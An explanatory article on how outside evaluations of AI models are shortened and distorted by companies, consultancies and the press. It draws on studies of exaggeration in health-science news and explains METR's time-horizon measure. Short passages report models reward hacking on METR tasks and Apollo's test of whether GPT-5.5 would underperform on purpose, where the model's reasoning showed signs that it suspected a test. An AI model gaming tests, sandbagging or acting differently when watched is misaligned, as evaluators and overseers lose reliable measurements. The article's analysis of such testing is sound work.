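# How third-party evaluations of AI are simplified and reused by companies, consultancies and the press

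## Outside evaluations of AI and who repeats their results

A third-party evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or review by an organization, called the evaluator, that neither built the system nor sells it. Evaluators measure, for example, how long a programming task a model can finish, whether it could help someone break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around its safety rules. AI companies, consultants, investors, vendors and journalists then repeat the results, usually in far fewer words, to people who will never read the evaluator's report.

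*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. "Assessment" covers both. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims. By that definition, a company that describes a week of outside testing as an audit is overstating what was done.

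An evaluator outside the developer is not necessarily independent of it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their findings and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, so a report that Kenya helped to write the evaluation would be accurate, but the record doesn't support a claim that Kenya evaluated the models.

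### Who the evaluators are

Some outside evaluators are private research organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR measures how much work AI models can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and runs models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles and keeps some of them secret so developers cannot train on the answers.

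Governments have their own evaluators, ten of which, from nine countries and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its current NIST web page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

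In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The office's "evaluations of SI capabilities" concern commercial models of the kind it tested before, so a journalist who quotes the phrase accurately can still mislead readers. The office is independent of the developers but hardly neutral on Chinese models, because its mandate includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries and working for "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

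Finally, product-testing bodies check finished products, such as weapons scanners or face-recognition software, against a set procedure. NIST does some of this too. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's newer programme tests AI models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers invite outside evaluators to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation" and informs decisions about release. The same result can therefore be used to check a company and to reassure its customers, and companies are tempted to shorten it when they use it for reassurance.

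### What a full result contains

Readers need to know what an evaluator set out to measure before they can interpret a score. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES asks evaluators to define this in advance and to state what it leaves out, because the definition limits the claims the result can support. A benchmark's name can hide which test was used. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of a family of tests that share the name.

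A model's estimated time horizon depends on the success threshold, even when the tasks are the same. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. The Decoder reported that the figure drops to 27 minutes at 80%.

Results also depend on the set-up, which includes the model version, its settings, its safeguards, the tools it may use and its computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives particular weight to the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The budget can matter as much. When UK AISI raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such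 a test applies only to the budget used, and a larger one might well have produced a higher score.

A full result also includes its statistical uncertainty, commonly as a confidence interval. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks drawn at random from a much larger pool and completes 50. With a different draw, it might have completed 46 or 55. For an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks, the simplest formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives about 40% to 60%. The "95%" means that if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the model's true success rate. With 25 tasks instead of 100, the interval for the same score would be roughly 30% to 70%.

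METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Repeating only the single estimate makes the result look more precise than it is. Some published results include no range, because common ways of reporting benchmarks can "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty", according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

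An interval of this sort covers chance variation but not the evaluator's judgement calls, so a full result also needs caveats. METR's first pass on GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR (2026) also warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Its standard method, which counts flagged cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours, but counting the same attempts as successes pushed the result beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test. eWeek put that caveat in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

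Other caveats concern whether the model suspected a test. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. "GPT-5.5 did not underperform on purpose" accurately reports the behaviour, but readers who see only that sentence will trust it more than Apollo's evidence warrants.

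Many results are missing details of the test before anyone retells them. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. These gaps matter less to general readers, who can understand a score without knowing the model's randomness setting. The lack of documentation is more troubling. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they measured, which includes a benchmark's purpose and known limitations. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a reader who doubts a number can seldom look up a second measurement.

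### The documents a result passes through

Between the evaluator and the public stand several kinds of document, each with a different job.

| Document | Who writes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | The evaluator | To record the test in enough detail for specialists to judge it |
| Summary post | The evaluator | To give the main finding to readers with a few minutes |
| System card | The developer | To report a model's tests and safeguards when the model comes out |
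| Risk report | The developer | To account periodically for the dangers of its models and how it manages them |
| Press story | A journalist | To tell readers what is new and why it matters |
| Consultancy article | An advisory firm | To guide managers, and to win them as clients |
| Investor essay | A fund or analyst | To argue for a view of where the market is going |
| Sales page | A vendor | To persuade a buyer |

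Results do not always follow the order in this table. A journalist may work from the summary post, a consultant from the press story, and a vendor from one line of a report in which its product did well. The first public version may also be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards and executives receive an auditor's full report while outsiders get a summary or a redacted text. Developers sometimes have the right to approve what an evaluator publishes. Some omissions protect the public. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours maximum transparency about aims and methods but would withhold test material on biological weapons or cyberattacks, because the material could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data.

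Evaluation results eventually reach people who use them to make decisions, few of whom could repeat the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports.

### What each party can see

How far a distorted result spreads depends on who can check it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe six types of actor: model providers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Providers see the most because they have user data, commercial figures and internal test results as well as all the public information. Evaluators design the tests and publish the scores, and some also sell services to the companies they score. Consumers, who include large firms, cannot judge most capabilities directly, so they rely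 on scores from public rankings and the news. Regulators do not observe a model's true capabilities or its users' satisfaction, and act on published results, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Funders go by scores, sales, past incidents and the tone of the coverage, while journalists watch scores, markets, incidents and regulators.

Press coverage thus influences the judgement of consumers, regulators and funders, none of whom can check a story against the model's real abilities. The companies with the inside knowledge to correct an error also have products to sell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly points out that frontier companies hold most of the privileged information, while firms across the economy deploy tools that others built.

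Dave and colleagues turned their map into a computer simulation to generate hypotheses, not to measure any real market. To imitate public reporting, they let a published score rise but never fall. METR's cut from 13 hours to 6 shows that evaluators do revise results downwards, but not whether people who quoted the first number also correct it. The simulation includes no consultancies, and its media actor affects how much attention a provider gets, not how anyone words a finding. Identifying changes in wording requires comparing the evaluation with the text that repeats it.

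### Four questions for a retold result

For each pair of texts, the same four questions apply:

1. Did the writer drop a condition, meaning anything the result depends on, such as the task type, success rate, set-up, date or model version?
2. Did the writer widen the scope, for example from one model to "AI", or from test tasks to a whole job?
3. Did the writer change the certainty, by turning an estimate into a fact or a firm finding into a maybe?
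4. Does the change overstate or understate, and is it capability or danger that comes out too large or too small?

Take an invented finding:

> In July, Model X completed 60 of 120 programming tasks (50%; 95% confidence interval 41% to 59%). Each task would take a skilled programmer about two hours, and the budget was $20 per task. The tasks were tidier than most real work.

A consultant writes, "AI can now do half of a programmer's job." The consultant has left out the month, the budget, the two-hour length and the interval, and has replaced Model X with "AI" and 120 tidy tasks with a whole job, which includes unclear requests and meetings. These changes overstate capability and, to a reader worried about employment, danger too.

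A sceptical columnist working from the same report writes, "Even the latest AI fails half the time on routine coding exercises." The number is right, but the sentence understates the result. The columnist describes tasks that take two hours of skilled work as "routine exercises" and omits the budget, so readers can't tell that Model X might have done better with more money.

Omitting a test condition can overstate or understate the risk, depending on the condition. NIST (2026) notes that developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can test dangerous capabilities thoroughly. If a summary omits this, readers may think the public product will do whatever the test version did. Omitting that a test had a small budget, on the other hand, makes a determined attacker look weaker than they are.

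A third writer says, "In one test, Model X finished about half of a set of two-hour programming tasks." This also omits most of the detail, but it uses "about" in place of the interval and limits the claim to "one test". A newspaper could print that sentence, though a purchasing memo would still need to include the budget. A shortened account distorts the result only if the missing detail would have led its readers to a different conclusion.

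METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper end because its task suite "doesn't have enough long tasks to confidently upper bound" the time horizon. The Decoder wrote that the upper limit is "likely noise from limited test data". This is vaguer than METR's explanation, but readers still learn not to believe the 20-hour figure.

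## What research on science news says about where exaggeration enters

When a news story claims more than the scientific paper it covers, the journalist may have added the extra claim, or it may already have been in the press release, the short announcement that a university or journal sends to reporters. To distinguish between these sources of exaggeration, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the paper behind each release and 668 print and online news stories.

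### How the coders decided

Coders rated the paper, the release and each story on the same scales. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it scored higher than anything in the paper. One scale, with seven levels, was for studies that had found only a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. The bottom two levels were no statement at all and a statement that no relationship existed. The researchers illustrated the other five, from weakest to strongest, by saying that wine is "associated with" higher cancer rates, is "linked to" cancer risk, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it or "increases" it.

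Coders rated advice on a scale from none, through hints and recommendations to professionals, to direct instructions to the public. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether the text mentioned only what was studied, implied a link to humans, or mentioned humans explicitly. A story about an animal experiment that included the phrase "a pregnant woman's stress" fell into the last group.

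For causal claims, the coders compared the main statement in a story's headline and first two sentences with the strongest statement anywhere in the paper's abstract and discussion. Searching more of the paper for a strong claim made it harder for a story to count as exaggerated. But because the coders used only the start of the story, one with a sweeping headline still counted as exaggerated even if a later paragraph was more careful.

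To check consistency, a second coder also coded 27% of the releases and papers and 21% of the stories. The two coders agreed 91% of the time. Their kappa score was 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The coders did not check whether the paper itself was right, so a story that faithfully repeated an exaggerated paper was scored as accurate. The researchers therefore expect their figures to be too low.

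In a follow-up study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues applied the same scales to 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*, and to 582 news stories.

### How much was already in the press release

In the table, "exaggerated" always means that the text went further than the paper. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

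| Who issued the release, and type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University: advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| University: cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| University: humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |
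| Journal: advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Journal: cause from correlation | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 (3.9 to 30.1) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For causal claims in the university study, 81% gives odds of 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, and 18% gives 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. The first is roughly 20 times the second. But 81% is only four and a half times 18%, so saying that news is 20 times as likely to exaggerate after an exaggerated release overstates the study's finding.

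An odds ratio also doesn't measure how much of the exaggeration in the news came from the release. We can estimate that by multiplying the rates by the story counts, but only roughly, because the researchers adjusted the rates for stories that shared a release. By this estimate, most of the exaggeration in the university study was already in the release. About 100 of some 130 stories with exaggerated advice followed a release that had exaggerated it. The figures were about 75 of 105 for causal claims and about 40 of 47 for animal research.

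The results differ in the journal study, where about 54 of 97 stories with exaggerated causal claims followed an exaggerated release, but only about 26 of 115 stories with exaggerated advice did. According to the 2016 abstract, the press release appears to be the main source of exaggeration in the news it inspires, but that doesn't fit the paper's own numbers for advice in journal releases. Exaggeration was less common in journal releases, so there was less of it for news stories to repeat, and most of the exaggerated advice that reached readers must have been introduced later.

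In 2014 Sumner and colleagues laid most of the responsibility for exaggeration in university press releases on scientists, who usually draft a release with a press officer and approve it before it goes out. In the follow-up, however, journal releases contained less exaggeration, although scientists tend to be less involved in writing them. This doesn't fit the belief of some researchers that their own involvement keeps publicity honest. Sumner and colleagues suggest the reason may be that universities compete with one another for attention more than the few leading journals do. They found no evidence of deliberate hype. A press officer who wants a shorter sentence may change "might increase" to "boosts" without noticing that the claim has changed.

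Neither study can prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Some findings may be easy to overstate, so a press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate them independently. But news stories share quotations and study details with press releases, which makes copying the more likely explanation in most cases. Settling the question requires changing the releases and seeing whether the news changes, and researchers have since run such trials. The share of releases with overstated causal claims has also fallen.

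### What happens to caveats, and to coverage

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that caveats keep a press release out of the news, a worry that would give press officers a reason to omit them. They pooled the university and journal releases, 996 in all, because caveats were too rare to study in either set alone. Of the releases with explicit advice, 15% contained a caveat about it, and 14% of those on correlational research contained one about cause. Among releases on correlational research, 63% of those with a caveat got at least one news story, compared with 47% of those without. For releases with advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

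News stories also included caveats more often when the press release did, though caveats were rare in the news overall. When a release contained a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when the release had none. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. Even when the release contained a caveat, more than half of the stories left it out.

The studies also found no evidence that exaggeration increases coverage, but they don't rule it out. In all three comparisons of university releases, exaggerated releases were covered more often, by about seven percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include advantages of 20 points or more. In the journal study, releases with exaggerated causal claims got more coverage (66% against 49%, again not significant), while those with exaggerated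 advice got less (34% against 53%).

The researchers warn that journalists may notice caveats partly because they are rare, and that reporters might start to skip them if every press release carried several.

### Exaggeration inside the paper

Both of these studies used the paper as their standard of comparison, so they could not detect problems within it. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) started one step earlier, with the conclusion of the paper's abstract. The researchers examined 70 press releases about randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison. They also found news stories about 41 of the trials.

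The researchers defined "spin" as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the new treatment, intentionally or not. The most common form in the abstracts was failing to acknowledge that the trial had found no statistically significant effect on its primary outcome, the result it was designed to measure. Other forms included emphasising a favourable subgroup and treating a failure to find a difference between two treatments as proof that they worked equally well.

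Of the 70 abstracts, 28 had spin in their conclusions. The press release had spin for 26 of those 28, but for only 7 of the other 42. After the researchers adjusted for journal type and trial size, a release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11). No other factor they tested independently predicted spin in the release. Spin appeared in 48% of releases by press officers and 47% of those by other writers. Sumner and colleagues note that only four of the 41 cases with news coverage had spin in the story but none in the abstract.

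The team also tested whether spin changes what readers believe. Separate pairs of assessors read the full paper, the press release or the news story, and judged from that text alone whether patients should get the treatment. Based on the papers, they rated 38 of the 70 treatments beneficial, 18 neutral and 14 not beneficial. Based on the press releases, they rated 55 beneficial, 2 neutral and 13 not beneficial. The number of unfavourable ratings barely changed, but most of the neutral ones became favourable. Assessors overestimated the benefit from 48% of the releases with spin and from 8% of those without.

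The study is small, and identifying spin takes more judgement than rating the strength of a phrase like "might increase". Agreement between the two coders was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.56, and they settled their differences by discussion. Still, the result suggests that exaggeration starts before the press release, in the scientists' own abstract. If the abstract describes the trial too favourably, the public can be misled even when the press officer follows the abstract and the reporter follows the release.

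Counting exaggerated news stories doesn't show where the exaggeration entered unless the stories are traced back to their sources. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health* examined 130 stories from Google's health news and found at least one kind of spin in 88% of them, but did not determine whether the spin came from the scientific articles or from the journalists. The 88% figure alone supports calls for better health information but gives little indication of who should provide it.

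### Why hedges disappear

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, explains how exaggeration can enter science news without anyone being careless. She compared research reports in the journal *Science* with short items on the same discoveries in a popular magazine from the same publisher. A research report, she argues, resembles a speech in a law court, because its author has to convince sceptical experts that something happened. A popular article is closer to a speech at an awards ceremony. Its readers want to hear why the discovery is wonderful or what use it will be, and a hedge such as "appears" makes the discovery harder to celebrate.

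One pair of texts describes a tropical bee that eats carrion, one by the scientist who discovered it and one from a magazine. The scientist wrote that this species had lost the structures for transporting pollen. The magazine called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen", but the scientist had just found one unknown bee and could not rule out others with the same trait. The scientist also wrote that the bees "appear" to break down flesh with a secretion, and that observations were "suggesting" that they pass food to their nest mates. The magazine left out both words and described the whole process as fact.

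Writers can also make a claim seem more certain by choosing which facts to include. A paper on the unusual genetic similarity of cheetahs noted that northern elephant seals, moose, polar bears and Yellowstone elk also have low genetic variation. For the scientists, these comparisons made a surprising result easier to believe. The magazine left out all four and compared cheetahs with specially bred laboratory mice. That comparison was accurate, but it made cheetahs sound much stranger.

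In a 1980 paper on mathematical ability in girls and boys, the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley introduced their explanation with "We favor the hypothesis that" and conceded that their data were "consistent with numerous alternative hypotheses". *Newsweek* quoted their conclusion directly but began the quotation after "that", which turned a hypothesis they favoured into a finding. The magazine also used a striking result from a group of just 22 pupils, which the researchers had left out when they described the extremes in their results.

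Fahnestock relates this to an old scheme from legal rhetoric, in which people argue first about whether something happened, then about its cause, then whether it is good or bad, and finally what to do. The paper was still on the first question. *Time* treated that question as settled in its opening sentence, asked about the cause in its second, and ended with how to help girls. When critics challenged the study in *Science* a few weeks later, the popular press did not report their objections. Fahnestock thinks general readers would push a finding through these stages themselves even if a journalist didn't, because they want to know what it means for them.

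Fahnestock chose her examples to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also doubted that anyone could measure it neatly. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had sorted scientific statements into five types by certainty, from open speculation to things that insiders find too obvious to say. Fahnestock thought such a scale might bring "specious rigor" to the subject. For example, when James Watson and Francis Crick wrote that it had "not escaped our notice" that their structure for DNA suggested a copying mechanism, biologists understood that they were announcing something enormous, but a coder who went by the wording would have marked the sentence as modest.

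### Who doubts a result most

Changes in wording may also reflect real differences in belief between people closer to the work and people further from it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposes a curve that plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the work. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have seen the awkward results and know which choices could have gone the other way. Uncertainty is lowest, the "trough", among people who are committed to the technology or rely on it but don't do the work themselves. It is highest among people who are hostile to the technology or back a rival. MacKenzie uses the curve to question the natural assumption that those closest to a technology trust it most and that outsiders fear it because they know little about it.

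This would help explain why a manager or press officer repeats a result with more confidence than its author had, without meaning to mislead. They may never have seen the reasons for doubt. The same explanation also predicts that opponents who retell the result will take every caveat as proof that it is worthless.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, rejected the first part of the curve. In a comment on the blog post *Trusting the Models* (2006), she recalled writing that modellers "do not necessarily have a consistent, 'healthy skepticism'" towards their models, and said she had done so to refute MacKenzie. People who spend years on a model can become attached to it. Yavchitz and colleagues' study of trial abstracts is consistent with this, since the researchers who reported the trials were as close to the data as anyone could be and 40% of their conclusions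 had spin. People close to the work have the information they need to doubt it, but their careers may also depend on the result.

### Whether "distortion" is a fair charge

So far the scientific paper has served as the original and everything else as a more or less faithful copy. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner criticised this picture in a 1990 article, which the reading notes *Hilgartner. (1990) The dominant view of popularization* (2008) summarise and quote. He called it the "dominant view", in which scientists first produce genuine knowledge, popularisers then spread simplified versions, and any difference between the two counts as damage.

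Hilgartner considered three ways to separate genuine science from its popular version, and found that each failed. The first is setting, which counts whatever scientists tell each other as science, but there are many degrees of expertise and many kinds of forum. Precision also varies by degree, with no obvious place to draw a line. Originality fails because a claim becomes an accepted fact only after other scientists have tested, argued over and restated it, and even a single paper states its result in several ways. Bauer and Jensen (2011) describe the alternative that Hilgartner and others proposed, a continuum from technical talk in the laboratory, through conferences and published papers, to lectures and popular writing. *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization* (2003) surveys later work that also questions whether knowledge flows only from experts to a public that knows nothing.

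If there is no clear line between appropriate simplification and distortion, Hilgartner argues, experts decide when a simplification has gone too far, and they do so when it suits them. Scientists freely simplify their work to win support for a research programme or to interest investors, and call that appropriate, but they can call it distortion when outsiders simplify. Journalists remain exposed to the charge, he wrote, "even if they accurately repeat statements made to them by scientists".

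Fahnestock describes a magazine item on hibernating bears, which reported that the animals turn a waste product in their blood into protein and that the research might one day help people with kidney disease. The first claim was not in the scientific paper, but the magazine had got it from the lead author. Sumner's coders would compare an item like this with the paper, so they could record an exaggeration even though the writer had reported the scientist correctly.

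Much of the coding method survives Hilgartner's objection because the coders only judged whether one text made a stronger claim than another. That comparison works on a continuum and doesn't require a line between science and popularisation. "Increases" is stronger than "might increase" wherever we think distortion begins. Different coders also agreed closely, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.97 in the two studies.

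The method can't establish that a step up the scale was wrong. Sumner and colleagues admit that some of what they counted, especially health advice, may have been "entirely appropriate rephrasing", and they offer "message creep" as another name for it. That would have been the better label throughout, since "exaggeration" implies a judgment that the scale can't support. By using the paper as the baseline, they also keep the ranking that Hilgartner objected to, with the scientist's text at the top. But the ranking didn't favour the scientists in this case, because it led to the conclusion that they had approved many of the overstatements for which people blame reporters.

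The two Sumner papers contain an example of Hilgartner's point about single texts. The abstract of the 2016 paper gives odds ratios of 9.6 and 9.5 for the link between caveats in releases and caveats in news. The results section gives 9.5 for advice and 7.6 for causal claims, and the published percentages agree with the results section. A careful writer who quotes the abstract will therefore repeat the larger number for causal claims. Similarly, the text reports "no evidence" that exaggeration increased coverage, while a chart heading reads "No Effect".

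Yavchitz and colleagues' reading test avoids part of the difficulty. It compares the conclusions of people who see only the short version with those of people who see the full one. Researchers can therefore accept harmless simplification and still identify a misleading text in which every sentence is true. However, somebody has to judge what the full version supports.

### From health research to AI evaluations

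All of these percentages come from studies of health research and the news about it, so they can't be applied to AI, but the same way of tracing exaggeration can. If a newspaper overstates an AI result, the place to look first is the evaluator's own summary, then whatever the developer published, and only then what the journalist added. The finding about caveats is also encouraging for evaluators, because it gives no indication that they would lose coverage by stating a test's main limitation near the top of a summary. Journalists are unlikely to report a limitation they never see. A caveat can sometimes be the news, as in eWeek's headline about GPT-5.6 Sol, which led with the dependence on scoring rules.

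The leap from animals to humans also resembles the leap from test tasks to real work, or from a simulated network to a real company's. In each case, researchers test a stand-in because testing the real thing would be too slow, expensive or dangerous, but readers care only about the real thing. University press releases made the leap from animals to humans 36% of the time, even though the difference between a mouse and a person is much more obvious than the difference between a tidy programming task and a programmer's working day.

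Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Evaluators such as METR often write their own publicity, so the same people may produce the full report and the short post that journalists read. They know the caveats, but the trial abstracts show that authors can oversell their own results. Many evaluations also have no peer-reviewed version. Peer review didn't keep spin out of the abstracts, but it gave coders a fixed text for comparison, whereas an evaluator's web page can change after the first stories appear.

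The biggest difference between AI evaluations and the health studies is that the company whose AI product was tested may announce the result itself. The health studies offer little evidence about this. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin at similar rates in trials with commercial funding (45%) and in the rest (49%), but a sample of 70 could easily miss a real difference, and funding a trial is not the same as writing the announcement. They also put industry and institutions in a single category for releases that did not come from a press officer, so that category can't show how companies describe their own products.

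AI results can also be distorted in more ways. The Sumner studies counted only claims that had been made stronger, and spin by definition favours the treatment. A developer may have reason to overstate a model's abilities and understate its dangers in the same document, while a campaigner or a newspaper may exaggerate the dangers. Coders who looked only for excessive enthusiasm would miss the exaggerated dangers.

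A content analysis of AI evaluation news on the Sumner model would therefore need separate scales for capability and danger, each covering claims weaker than the source's as well as stronger ones. The capability scale might run from "completed half of these test tasks" through "can do tasks like these" and "could do a programmer's work" to "does a programmer's work". The people coding the stories would have to trace each one to the text its writer used, which might be the evaluator's report, its summary post or the developer's system card. They would also need a rule for results that the evaluator later revised. METR, for example, cut its first time horizon for GPT-5.4 by more than half, so a story that gave the first figure could be accurate or badly overstated depending on whether it ran before or after the revision.

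## How METR's time-horizon measure became a business forecast

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Such a steady trend is easy to extrapolate, and in September 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey told managers that AI might do four days of unsupervised work by 2027. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital gave company founders dates by which AI could do a day's, a year's and a century's work. Both forecasts depend on what METR's hours measure, which is easy to misunderstand.

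### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and records how long they take. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours instead of two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

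Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Software can check whether an attempt succeeded, though human reviewers look at any run that might involve reward hacking. METR now knows how long each task takes a human and how often the model completed it.

It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. If *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is:

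*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

The slope, *β*, sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and that chance is one half. METR publishes *h* as the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The formula predicts that it will complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. To find the horizon for some other success rate, we can turn the formula round:

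*t* = *h* / 2^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *β*)

For 80%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, which is a factor of about five. The two-hour model therefore has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

GPT-5 came very close to this invented example. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) passed on METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. But dividing the 50% horizon by five doesn't give the 80% horizon for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes differ by a factor of almost eleven, which means a flatter curve, with a slope of about 0.4. Its 50% horizon is more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer.

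Even that comparison relies too heavily on the 80% figure. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, published a list of common misreadings on METR's website in January 2026. He called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and explained that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit results on short and long tasks separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks may therefore have a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it gets no worse at short ones.

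The method does not work at a 99% success rate. With *p* = 0.99, the formula gives the two-hour model a horizon of about 36 seconds, but nothing in the data supports that number. Kwa estimated that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

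People also misunderstand the 50%. It could mean that the model always completes the same half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could get a lot of work out of such a model, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

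### What METR's own summary left out

METR announced the measure in the post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In the opening summary, METR predicts that in under five years AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) will "independently complete" a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. The summary keeps the restriction to software but gives no success rate, though "a large fraction" suggests one.

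METR is bolder in its conclusion, writing that if the trend lasts until the end of the decade, the leading AI systems "will be capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects". That sentence keeps the condition about the trend but omits the restriction to software and the 50% success rate. A journalist who quoted it accurately would still be claiming more than METR had measured. The research on health news likewise found that much of the exaggeration was already in the text that the source had written for outsiders.

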